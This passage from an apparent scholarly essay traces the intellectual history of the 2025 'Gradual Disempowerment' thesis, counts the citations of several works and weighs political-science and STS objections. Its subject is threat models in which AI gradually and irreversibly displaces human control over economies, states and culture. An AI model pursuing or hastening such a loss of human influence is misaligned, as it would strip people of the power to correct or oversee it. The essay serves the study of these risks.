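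Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but it gives little reason to expect a collapse without recovery, because most economies were growing again within about a year. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects. She replies that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should build the monitoring it requires, though she accepts that they do not yet know where the critical thresholds lie.

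Kasirzadeh names several earlier authors who had looked beyond the decisive view, including Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who argued in 2022 that existing AI could add to existential risk. She claimed that philosophers had not yet properly defended the idea.

### How independent the two lines were

The reference lists suggest that the two communities mostly worked apart. Critch and Russell trace the history of their subject from Samuel Butler through Karel Čapek's play about robots to Turing, Norbert Wiener and the mathematician I. J. Good. They don't cite Ellul, Mumford, Weizenbaum, Winner, Pasquale, Zuboff, Kalluri, Crawford or Whittaker. They do cite a 2020 paper on auditing algorithms by Deborah Raji, Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics researchers, so they knew the field and borrowed its methods but not its account of power. Neff cites no AI safety researchers. Kasirzadeh attributes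 this separation partly to worldviews common in AI safety, such as effective altruism and longtermism, which some AI ethics researchers find objectionable or irrelevant.

The separation was never complete. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay was not independent of STS, because Dafoe had engaged closely with Winner's work four years earlier. Both lines also draw on Wiener. Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's 1960 article on machines that act too fast for people to correct, and Critch and Krueger quote it too. They also discuss *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book on why complex systems fail. In section 1.2 of their report, they write that problems of fairness, accountability and transparency could become matters of human survival as AI grows more powerful. By December 2024 it was no longer unusual to cite both lines together. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*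 (2024) lists Critch and Russell, Kasirzadeh and the older work on the ethics of language models in its bibliography.

The table lists the works by date. A full match means the work contains the component in a form equivalent to the 2025 version, and a partial match corresponds to Merton's anticipation. The table leaves out vaguer resemblances.

| Date | Work | Line | Full match | Partial match |
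|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bostrom | AI safety | Drift, competitive pressure, permanence | None |
| 2015 | Pasquale | AI ethics | None | Drift, mutual reinforcement |
| January 2019 | Zuboff | AI ethics | None | Implicit alignment, mutual reinforcement |
| February 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | AI safety | Drift | Competitive pressure |
| March 2019 | Christiano | AI safety | Drift, competitive pressure, permanence | Mutual reinforcement |
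| June 2020 | Critch and Krueger | AI safety | Drift, implicit alignment (economy only), permanence | Competitive pressure |
| July 2020 | Kalluri | AI ethics | None | Drift |
| 2021 | Crawford | AI ethics | None | Mutual reinforcement |
| 2021 | Leggett | Both | None | Drift, permanence |
| Late 2021 | Whittaker | AI ethics | None | Competitive pressure, mutual reinforcement |
| June 2023 | Critch and Russell | AI safety | Drift, competitive pressure, implicit alignment (economy only), permanence | Mutual reinforcement |
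| January 2024 | Kasirzadeh | Both | Mutual reinforcement, permanence | Drift |
| November 2024 (talk) | Neff | AI ethics | None | Mutual reinforcement |

Zuboff's book, the Lawfare essay and Christiano's post all appeared within about nine weeks in early 2019, and Kalluri's comment followed Critch and Krueger's report by less than a month. People who read different books were evidently reacting to the same companies and the same advances in machine learning. The most interesting overlap is on implicit alignment, where Zuboff and Critch and Krueger all claim that companies treat people better while they need them. Zuboff reached this claim through the history of capitalism and democracy, whereas Critch and Krueger started from Turing's lecture and reasoned about trade. By Merton's argument about multiple discovery, their agreement slightly supports the shared claim, but not the further claim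 that AI will end the need.

AI ethics writers had described lasting concentrations of power in detail, but none of them said these would be permanent. This is because they were trying to persuade courts, legislators, workers and voters to take power back from the identifiable people and companies gaining it, which would make no sense if the loss were irreversible. AI safety researchers define their subject by irreversible outcomes, so they looked for the point of no return and paid less attention to who was profiting before then. AI ethics researchers can therefore truthfully say that their field described much of the process before 2025, though AI safety researchers are also right that it did not describe the irreversible outcome.

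## What the 2025 safety writing cited and left out

Kulveit and colleagues posted their preprint on 28 January 2025 and a second version the next day, so their bibliography shows whom they credited before critics could object. The paper has 19 pages and, by a hand count, 70 references. Each reference is counted in only one group, based on its field. Blog and forum posts, podcasts, news reports and essays that appeared only on websites form a separate group, whatever their subject.

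AI safety is the largest group, with 16 references, followed by political science and public administration with 14. Economics and business have ten, and informal writing and the press also have ten. Sociology, media studies and history have eight, and research on cultural evolution and other sciences has seven. AI ethics has three, and STS and law have one each.

Of the 70 references in "Gradual Disempowerment", 44 are neither AI safety research nor web writing and journalism, which makes it hard to believe that AI safety researchers read only one another. The paper cites economists, political scientists and scholars of cultural evolution, but almost nothing from the two fields that specialise in how technology affects society.

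The classification of three references is debatable. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, for instance, has many readers in STS, and Kasirzadeh is a philosopher whose work could count as either AI ethics or AI safety. If all three references counted as STS or AI ethics, the two fields together would still have at most seven of the 70.

### Which references the argument needs

Imagining a paper without a given reference is one way to tell whether that reference supports a step in the argument or merely accompanies a sentence.

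Kulveit and colleagues rely on simulations by Korinek and Suh to show how wages could rise and then collapse. Without those simulations, they could still say that labour's share of income might fall, but not describe the path it might take. They rely even more on the research on rentier states, because it is their closest thing to a historical test of implicit alignment.

Lipsky's book and the work of Maynard-Moody and Musheno support a smaller step in the argument, the premise that states have relied on their employees' judgement as well as on citizens' taxes. Maynard-Moody and Musheno collected stories from police officers, teachers and counsellors, who often decided a case as much by what they thought of the person as by the rule. Most readers would accept the premise without a reference. All three researchers were mainly interested in officials who had discretion, and much less in what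 happens after software has taken it away.

Mireille Hildebrandt, the only legal scholar on the list, has argued that law depends on people being able to dispute what a text means, which becomes difficult when a computer simply produces a result. Her work fits the claim that AI might come to draft and interpret legislation. Citron's article on due process is missing, although its Colorado case bears directly on that claim.

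"Gradual Disempowerment" depends less on the social theorists it cites. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote about how individual action and social institutions continually remake each other, and the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan argued that a medium changes society more than its content does. Both are reasonable to cite in a paper on societal systems, but none of the six claims depends on them. Gillespie's work is more relevant because he studied how the algorithms that rank and filter information influence what the public knows, and the paper's argument about culture needs some account of that kind.

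The one STS reference is Dafoe's 2015 article, which explains why people who refuse a technology tend to lose ground. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this point throughout. The article also partly defends technological determinism, which much of STS rejects, so a reader who knew STS only through this article would get a rather unrepresentative impression of the field.

The references to Leggett and Kasirzadeh matter most to the credit dispute. Both had described slow threats to humanity's existence and had addressed AI ethics researchers as well as people worried about catastrophe. By citing them, Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged recent predecessors outside the usual AI safety literature. It would be wrong to say that they credited nobody in AI ethics, though they included only three such references.

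### The missing names

The list contains nothing by Winner, Ellul, Mumford, Weizenbaum, Zuboff or Eubanks. It does include McLuhan, who belongs to the same period as the first three, so age doesn't explain their absence. His best-known book, *Understanding Media*, came out in 1964, the same year as Mumford's essay on two kinds of technology and the English edition of Ellul's *The Technological Society*.

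The omission of Zuboff is probably the hardest to excuse. Her book was recent and widely read, and she argued in it that companies grow indifferent to the public once they no longer need it as workers and customers. Mumford came even closer to the 2025 argument when he wrote about obedience, but only in a few sentences of a short essay, which are easy to miss. Ellul and Winner had described unplanned drift at length, so a sentence naming them would have been fair. The omission of Eubanks matters least to the question of credit, because she documented what automation did to poor families and did not predict a general loss of human influence.

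Section 6.1 of "Gradual Disempowerment" lists disciplines that could help and does not mention science and technology studies (STS). This omission matters little, because the list includes political science and sociology. Winner is a political theorist, and Ellul taught the history and sociology of institutions, so a thorough reader of those fields would reach their books without having heard of STS. Finding the older books required a longer search within fields the paper had already named.

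Lack of space explains little about the omissions. The conference version by Kulveit and colleagues is shorter, and position papers do not promise to survey everything written on their subject. But the conference limits the length of the main text and not the reference list, so the paper could have cited earlier work even with less room to discuss it.

None of this shows what the six authors had read. They may have known Winner's work and thought it too remote to cite, or they may never have come across it. Only their own statements or earlier writings could show which.

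### Four more texts from 2025

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours has a page for readers who might want to work on the problem, *Gradual disempowerment* (Fenwick, 2025). It summarises the argument of the January paper and ends with a list headed "Learn more", which had 13 items in April 2026. Five were interviews by 80,000 Hours, and a sixth was its article on longtermism, the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

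The other seven were these:

- *Gradual Disempowerment*
- Kasirzadeh's paper on two types of existential risk
- Christiano's *What failure looks like*
- *TASRA*, by Critch and Russell
- Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse*
- Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*
- Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*

Fenwick recommends a background in philosophy, history, economics, sociology or political science, in addition to machine learning. Yet the list includes nothing from the scholarly literature of history, sociology or political science. The page also names four organisations where a reader might do relevant research: the group that led the January paper, Forethought Research, Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities. According to a footnote, Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. People use such pages to decide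 what to study, so leaving older work off this list may do more to keep it from being noticed than leaving it out of a preprint's bibliography.

Drago and Laine published *The Intelligence Curse* as a series of essays in April 2025. The title alludes to the resource curse, the tendency of states with large oil or mineral revenues to do worse for ordinary citizens than states with more varied economies. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI could put governments and companies everywhere in a similar position. It says that powerful organisations care about people for two reasons: people bring them taxes or profits, and people can affect whether they stay in power. If AI brings in the money, the first reason disappears.

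This is very close to implicit alignment. Drago and Laine link to the January paper in their introduction, and they thank more than thirty people for reading drafts, starting with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors. So the resemblance was not independent discovery, at least by the time the series appeared.

They cite through links and footnotes instead of a bibliography, so a count would not be comparable with the others, but readers can still see which sources support their conclusions. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they rely on Korinek and Suh for the claim that wages could plummet. They also cite Matthew Barnett's estimate, which he calls a guess, that wages have roughly a one in three chance of crashing below subsistence before 2045 and a two in three chance before 2125.

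Drago and Laine rely more heavily on *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality. Scheidel argues that all large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. They use this to argue that governments are unlikely to choose to redistribute wealth from AI, and that whoever owns capital when AI replaces labour will keep the advantage permanently. Without Scheidel's claim, their argument would be much weaker, because it would be unclear why voters couldn't simply demand redistribution.

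By contrast, their account of how companies would shed staff relies mostly on news reports, company announcements and blog posts. The account has six stages, from a fall in entry-level hiring to a company with no human employees, and they admit the last stage is the most speculative. The published research on how organisations adopt technology would have been a stronger basis.

They also quote Adam Smith's remark that people do not owe their dinner to the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer or the baker. It serves the same purpose as the cup of coffee in the January paper. Smith's remark, published in 1776, is a much older source than Zuboff for the observation that producers serve people out of self-interest. But he did not ask what would happen if customers had nothing left to offer. In Merton's terms the remark is an adumbration, which is not enough to give Smith priority for gradual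 disempowerment.

Two 2025 articles in *AI & Society* came from outside the group of writers who shared drafts and linked to each other's work. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes how people lose skills such as critical thinking, decision-making and care for others once they depend on machines for them. Krook describes the danger as "that humans will become more like machines". Bainbridge had made a narrower version of this argument about plant operators in 1983, and Critch and Krueger had warned of human enfeeblement in 2020. Krook posted his article two months after *Gradual Disempowerment*, and he treats the loss of skill as an existential threat in itself.

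The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) wrote about a threat related to the one Kasirzadeh had described, and he credited her in a two-sentence footnote on the first page. He explained that they frame the problem differently and use different evidence, and that this strengthens the case for taking such threats seriously. His reasoning resembles Merton's on multiple discovery, so crediting her also supported his own argument.

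### Follow-up work in 2026

If the complaints about missing credit had changed people's citation habits, writing from 2026 should cite more widely. Two texts from that spring offer early but conflicting evidence.

Subramanyam Sahoo wrote the first, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), as a fellow of an AI safety mentoring programme in Cambridge. It starts from the familiar observation that governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow ones. Sahoo argues that AI systems that choose what officials see would make this worse. Government departments would devote their money and best staff to emergencies, and the experts in prevention would leave. People would still vote and hold office, but eventually they could no longer challenge what the AI systems recommended.

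The second text is *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026) by Jason Collins, a blogger who had previously argued for handing more decisions to AI. He became interested in the subject during a course run by BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to AI safety. The list includes 20 works, and Collins warns that some may not appear on standard AI safety lists.

The table applies the same sorting rule to all four lists that allow a count.

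| Kind of work | Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025 | Fenwick, as of April 2026 | Sahoo, March 2026 | Collins, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 16 | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| Political science and public administration | 14 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Economics and business | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Blogs, forums, podcasts and press | 10 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Sociology, media studies and history | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cultural evolution, psychology and other science | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
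| AI ethics | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| STS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **70** | **13** | **43** | **20** |

The January 2025 paper cites the widest range of sources of the four. Genre explains part of the difference, since a reading list for beginners should be short and a research paper shouldn't depend on podcasts. But Sahoo also wrote a research paper, and almost half of that paper's references are to AI safety and governance.

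Sahoo does cite classic research on organisations, some of it from the 1960s and 1980s. What that research contributes is another matter, because the paper includes a mathematical model that takes its numbers from the cited works. The main equation is

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αU(t)).

C is an institution's capacity to question AI recommendations, and D is the share of decisions it leaves to AI. U equals 1 in a year when staff do not use this capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the rate at which capacity declines through delegation, at 0.08 a year, and α, the rate at which it declines through disuse, at 0.09. An institution that delegated everything and let its staff fall out of practice would therefore lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and half its original capacity in under four years. In the simulations, the point of no return comes at about 18 years if nobody intervenes.

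Sahoo's argument depends on those two rates, and some of the sources cited for them do not seem to support them. For the loss through disuse, Sahoo cites a 2009 article by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues as evidence that cognitive skills decline by 10–20% a month. That article, "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", is about how people forget words within seconds. For the loss through delegation, Sahoo credits Leggett with a study of organisational succession that found a 10–15% loss of capability at each major change of role. This looks like a mistake, because Leggett's essay is about corporate capitalism as a form of superintelligence. Sahoo cites the same essay more plausibly elsewhere, for the idea that institutions can ruin people while behaving rationally.

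One of Sahoo's two citations of Leggett appears to describe a different work, so the number of citations is a poor guide to how carefully Sahoo read Leggett.

The omissions are also more serious than in the January paper, because Sahoo claims more originality. An appendix presents seven "novel conceptual contributions". One of them, "legitimacy laundering", is the idea that official channels for objecting to AI decisions can make an institution look accountable and so let it delegate even more. Green had published much the same criticism of human oversight in 2021. Another is a threshold beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild lost expertise. Weizenbaum and Bainbridge had described how organisations become unable to go back, though they proposed no numerical threshold. Sahoo's bibliography includes none of these three writers. But this is one workshop paper by one researcher, and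 it would be unfair to judge the year's safety writing by it.

Collins found little good research on how people lose skills to the latest AI systems, so he turned to older studies of automation, which Sahoo missed. These include work by Bainbridge and by Endsley and Kiris, and a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none. He also cites a 2025 survey of knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking.

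He begins from research since 1954 showing that statistical formulas can beat human judgement in some fields. He wants society to have those benefits, but he worries about competition removing people from decisions altogether. He widens the list to include psychology but not the critics of technology. He cites nothing from STS or AI ethics, and he leaves out Kasirzadeh.

Christiano's post, *TASRA* and the January paper appear on all three of the later lists. Kasirzadeh appears on two of them, and Drago and Laine on a different two. A standard set of readings has evidently begun to form, and its history of the idea starts in 2019 with Christiano's post, which Collins calls a precursor of the thesis. A student who relied on these lists would not learn that people had written about the subject in the 1960s.

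It is harder to say whether one STS reference in 70 is unusually low, because there is no obvious figure to compare it with. The neglect is on both sides, since Neff cited no AI safety researchers.

Reference lists can also make the communities look further apart than they are. Sahoo cites a March 2025 research agenda for "sociotechnical" approaches to AI safety, whose authors include David Krueger and Deger Turan, and a paper from later that year on aligning AI and institutions together. Duvenaud and Kasirzadeh are both among the second paper's co-authors, so within a year of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors was publishing with the philosopher who had the strongest recent claim to have anticipated it.

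## What the 2025 argument added, and where older scholarship contradicts it

Ellul had described unplanned drift and competitive pressure by 1954, and Bostrom had written about irrevocable decline by 2002. A year before the 2025 paper appeared, Kasirzadeh explained how damage in one part of society can spread to the rest. Anything Kulveit and colleagues added is most likely in their account of implicit alignment. Their argument rests mostly on this account, and they took much of it from political science, which they cite.

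### Why rulers bargained with their subjects

In its section on the state, *Gradual Disempowerment* draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whose *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) covers a thousand years of history. Tilly argues that rulers who wanted to fight wars needed money, food and men from their subjects. They could take some of this by force, but people hid their grain, deserted or rebelled, so bargaining was often easier. In return for taxes and recruits, rulers conceded, mostly with reluctance, representative assemblies, courts and, much later, pensions and wider voting rights.

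Taxation also made states depend on their own officials. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) recounts that how a state raised money influenced its form, and that a government could not tax a whole population without records and a bureaucracy. A government that collected most of its revenue from a few AI companies would need fewer taxpayers and fewer officials.

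Being useful does not protect people by itself. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers but gave them no say, because patrols, courts and overseers made refusing to work extremely dangerous. In Tilly's account, subjects gain influence when they can withhold something the ruler needs. They could therefore lose that influence even while the government still needs them, if it becomes better at forcing them to comply, for example through surveillance.

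Economic usefulness is not always necessary either. Pensioners no longer work or fight, yet governments court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, since they describe dependence on taxpayers as only one of the major drivers of democracy. But their argument also requires that voting rights would eventually weaken if hardly anyone's work mattered to the state. The example of pensioners doesn't test that claim, because they live among millions of people whose work still matters to the state.

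### From oil revenue to AI revenue

The nearest thing to a test comes from countries that depend on oil income. In 1987, the political economists Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, whom the 2025 paper also cites, edited *The Rentier State*, a book mostly about the Arab world. In a rentier state, a few people extract a resource, foreigners pay for it, and the government receives the money. The government can tax its citizens very little and spend some of the income on public jobs and subsidies for them, so it needs their agreement less.

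The 2025 paper's inference from oil to AI runs roughly like this:

1. Most governments rely heavily on taxes from their citizens, so they gain from having educated and productive people.
2. AI comes to do a large part of the work and innovation, and therefore generates a large part of economic output and tax revenue.
3. Governments then have less reason to invest in people and more reason to look after AI systems and the profits they generate.
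4. Citizens lose one of the main things that made the state involve them in politics, as the citizens of rentier states already have.

The second step assumes that a government can tax AI profits as easily as it can collect oil revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which considers what Britain could tax after automation, gives reasons to doubt this. If a British insurer replaces its claims staff with an AI system licensed from an American developer, the staff no longer pay income tax, and the insurer deducts the licence fee from its taxable profit. In the simulated economy, competition drives the return on ordinary capital to zero, so the lasting surplus goes to the AI's owner, who may be abroad. Ordinary corporation tax collects almost none of that surplus, and a tax on robots would not capture it either. Britain would have to put a levy on AI revenue or tax the licence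 fees as they left the country. Stronger competition between AI developers could shrink the surplus, leaving little to tax.

Most countries would therefore resemble an oil importer more than an oil exporter. Their governments would be short of money and, by Tilly's reasoning, would have to bargain with the AI companies that had it. That might be no better for citizens, but it differs from the danger in the rentier comparison, which best fits the home countries of the largest AI companies.

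Political scientists also disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the damage appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments had taken control of their oil industries and kept far more of the profit. If they are right, the effect depends on the state receiving the money, and it is doubtful that states would receive the money from AI. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and has remained one, so countries with strong institutions may resist the effect.

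Losing political influence is also different from becoming poor. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the comparison with oil states and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off by world standards but have little say in government. Their situation is closer to what the 2025 paper calls relative disempowerment.

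The same position paper recommends that governments tax AI before they lose all incentive to look after their people. By the rentier argument, such a tax could itself make the state independent of its citizens. Development economists have proposed a partial remedy for oil states, in which the government pays the revenue to citizens in cash and taxes some of it back, so that it has to ask them for money again. But the government can stop the payments, so these taxpayers have less leverage over it than people who earn their own wages.

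Another difference between oil and AI is that a government funded by oil still needs workers and soldiers. Iran under the Shah, one of the first countries that scholars called a rentier state, hardly needed taxpayers, but it depended on its oil workers and army. In late 1978 the oil workers went on strike and cut off much of the government's income, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the regime fell. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could replace security forces as well as the workers who generate revenue. The history of rentier states may therefore understate how much AI could reduce citizens' influence, but because of the same difference, it cannot show that AI would do so.

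### Who has the best claim to implicit alignment

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, applied similar reasoning to automation before the 2025 paper, in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021). He observed that nearly all states were dictatorships for most of the past five thousand years. He explained the shift to democracy with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept democracy more readily when they have less to fear from what voters want, or more to fear from a revolt.

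Industrialisation gave elites less reason to resist democracy and ordinary people more power to demand it. A car factory is harder to divide up than a landed estate, and its owners profit from educated workers, so they can tolerate much of what voters ask for. Urban crowds and armed conscripts can also threaten a government more easily than scattered farm labourers can. Garfinkel expected full automation to undo these changes. Strikes and refusing conscription would become useless, machines might suppress protests, and elites would gain nothing from educating everyone else. People living on welfare payments might demand more radical redistribution, giving owners another reason to fear elections. He warned that such theories are hard to confirm, but said he would bet against democracy if he had to.

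This is the political half of implicit alignment, including the replacement of people by machines. The 2025 version is a rediscovery of it in Merton's sense, with an important difference over who loses power. Garfinkel expected dictators and other elites to hold the power that ordinary people lost, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* claims that the elites may lose it too. That claim is the least well-supported part of the paper's argument.

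The idea was evidently familiar to some people in AI safety. In his blog post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the 2025 paper as a good paper at last and said he had been trying to make a version of the same point for a while with little success.

Political science has a stronger claim to implicit alignment than STS or AI ethics does. Mumford noticed in 1964 that automation removes a ruler's dependence on obedient people, and Zuboff made a similar point about companies in 2019, but neither had the political scientists' decades of evidence from actual states. The paper also cites political scientists often, so they have little to complain about. The accusation that the paper took its central idea from STS without credit therefore rests on one of STS's weaker claims.

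In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and writer Matthew Butterick quotes Winner's warning that society dismisses those who reject an entrenched technology's demands as dreamers and fools. He then quotes a remark that democracy depends on the average person having leverage from creating economic value. Winner's work still adds to the political science because people could lose the argument over a technology in the way he describes while they still had the economic power to stop it.

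### Total replacement and permanence

Kulveit and colleagues say two things are new. First, AI could replace people in nearly every role, whereas earlier technology mostly helped them do more. In their section on culture, they describe AI as the "first technology in history" that could replace human thought. Second, people would never recover the influence they lost.

As early as 1965, I. J. Good forecast an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used chess to illustrate the same forecast in his 2018 *Atlantic* essay, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. For several years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person and a computer working together could beat a computer playing alone. Then the programs improved so much that the human partner contributed almost nothing.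 Harari thought that even jobs requiring high intelligence and creativity might gradually disappear in the same way.

Chess also suggests a limit to this, because audiences still pay to watch human champions. People may keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them. "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that machines will compete even in art and companionship, but it is hard to know how many customers would accept a machine instead.

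The 2025 paper uses the old forecast in a more original way. When machines replaced weavers, many of the next generation found other work that employers needed done, so people as a whole kept their influence. If AI can also do the next job better and more cheaply, people have no other work to move into. They could be hurt even while some jobs remain, because in the simplified wage model the paper adapts, wages collapse before automation is complete.

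The claim that disempowerment would be permanent depends more on AI replacing people completely or almost completely. People have regained lost rights by striking, withholding taxes, deserting and rebelling, and these methods usually work because those in power need people's cooperation. If AI took over the economy, the administration and the armed forces, all of these methods would fail together. But if a country still needed human engineers to run its power stations, those engineers would have bargaining power.

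Bostrom, Christiano, and Critch and Russell had already described losses that nobody could reverse. The 2025 paper adds a general reason why people could not force their way back. This doesn't show that the new order would last, since states and companies run by AI could still fight one another or break down. In the abstract of the conference version, Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", which is easier to defend than "permanent", which they use later in the same sentence.

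The 2025 paper's account of culture also had a forerunner. In 2008 the psychologist Susan Blackmore began using the word "temes" for information that machines copy, vary and select, and warned that temes would spread whether or not this was good for people. She anticipated the idea of a culture without human hosts, but not the paper's point that human hosts had limited the spread of ruinous beliefs.

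For each component of the 2025 paper's argument, the table gives the earliest statement found with the same cause and effect, or the closest one if none matched. Several components appeared in partial form before the statements listed.

| Component | Earliest clear statement found | Grade of match | What the 2025 paper adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift without a plotter | Ellul, 1954 | Rediscovery | Very little beyond applying it to AI |
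| Competitive pressure | Ellul, 1954 | Rediscovery | Pressure to remove people, and not only to adopt better methods |
| Implicit alignment: the state | Garfinkel, 2021 | Rediscovery | The claim that rulers may lose control as well |
| Implicit alignment: the economy | Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Rediscovery | The same reasoning extended to governments and culture |
| Implicit alignment: culture | Blackmore, 2008 | Anticipation | The loss of a limit on beliefs that harm their followers |
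| Mutual reinforcement | Kasirzadeh, January 2024 | Rediscovery | Institutions that go on working well but no longer serve people |
| Permanence | Bostrom, 2002 | Rediscovery | A reason why people could not force their way back |

None of these earlier authors applied implicit alignment to the economy, the state and culture together. Combining them strengthens the argument, because a state that still depended on its citizens could correct an economy that no longer did, and workers who could still stop production could put pressure on a state that ignored them. People have much less chance of repairing either if neither depends on them. This combination is the paper's most substantial addition, though most of the ideas in it already existed.

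### The charge of technological determinism

Other scholars object that older research contradicts the argument. Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, made the fullest case in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), which examines Kasirzadeh's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment* as the two main examples of gradual scenarios. He credits both with considering politics, economics and culture as well as technology. But he thinks they use the social sciences superficially and remain technologically determinist, because in their scenarios technical progress drives events and people mostly watch.

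Jedlička's first objection is that both papers include only reinforcing feedback, which makes a change larger, as when frightened customers withdraw their money from a bank and frighten others into doing the same. He says nothing in their scenarios slows the decline because they leave out balancing feedback, which makes a change smaller, as when a thermostat turns off the heating.

This criticism misdescribes the 2025 paper. Kulveit and colleagues describe how voters, consumers and governments correct one another, and argue that these corrections would weaken as AI replaced people. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer that people might not manage to, because companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss measures to strengthen human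 influence. A fairer criticism would be that they spend much more effort explaining how resistance could fail than estimating how strong it would be.

Jedlička's second objection is that the scenarios leave out conflict and collective action. He accepts that the 2025 paper mentions revolt, but says it does so only in passing and assumes AI-assisted security forces would contain it. The paper does give a reason for this assumption, that protests have often depended on police and soldiers being unwilling to attack fellow citizens. But that reason applies best to a late stage, when machines have replaced most of the police and soldiers, and has little bearing on the years before, when a government would still need human troops.

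The historical cases of resistance that Jedlička cites had mixed results. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital crime. Farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. The courts punished them harshly, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom he cites, concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. His recent cases include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and the Hollywood writers' demands for protection from AI. The writers won limits on its use in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. He adds that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

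The writers' victory fits the theory of implicit alignment, because the studios still needed them to write scripts. The disagreement is largely about timing. People may succeed if they resist while employers and governments depend on them, but the same strike achieves nothing once AI can do their work.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI. The upheaval may come before the AI does. He draws on Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people make a false belief come true by acting on it, as in a bank run. In the 2025 paper, expectations also speed up the decline. Jedlička points out that a prediction can defeat itself too, if it alarms people enough that they prevent what it predicts. This is his best reason for doubting that the loss would be permanent, because alarm could lead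 people to resist earlier, while they still have leverage. Neither paper has evidence about which effect would be stronger.

He also imagines that the public might divide into "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals." The loyalists would include people whose jobs depend on the AI industry, and perhaps people attached to AI companions. The radicals would include people who had lost work or independence. Conflict between the two groups would make the path to disempowerment much less smooth than gradual scenarios suggest. But it could also help AI companies, since a protest movement is less dangerous to a government when half the population opposes the movement.

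### Different countries, one direction?

The third objection is that the 2025 paper assumes AI will spread in much the same way everywhere and produce a loss that is "global and permanent". Jedlička expects more variety because the European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States relies heavily on voluntary measures. He also argues that early decisions can have lasting effects, citing the British Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over railway gauge (the distance between the rails), and the American Civil War, after which one gauge gradually replaced more than twenty.

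These cases show that politics can decide a technology's design, but not that Britain or America could easily have done without railways, and in both countries one standard eventually won. Dafoe's theory of technological competition predicts this pattern, and Kulveit and colleagues rely on similar competition between states. To answer them, Jedlička would need to explain why a country that kept people in charge would not fall behind, or how it could withstand falling behind. His evidence that some choices become hard to reverse also somewhat supports the claim of permanence.

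He acknowledges that humanity could still lose control of AI permanently, and that the world might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. A failed revolt, he adds, can strengthen the existing order for decades or set a society's path permanently. His argument therefore makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it does not rule out gradual disempowerment by a more violent route.

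### Which part of STS?

Jedlička cites *Autonomous Technology* when he describes the determinism he rejects, though Winner did not simply hold that view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, the philosopher Mathias Risse reads Winner's later essay on the politics of artefacts as avoiding an "overbearing determinism" while attacking the idea that technology is neutral. Critics can therefore cite Winner as a predecessor of the 2025 argument in one complaint and as an example of its mistake in another.

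Jedlička takes the term "technological determinism" from Dafoe's 2015 article, which the 2025 paper also cites. But Dafoe defended a limited determinism that rests on competition between groups of people. Because that mechanism is social, a critic cannot dismiss it just by showing that technology has no will of its own.

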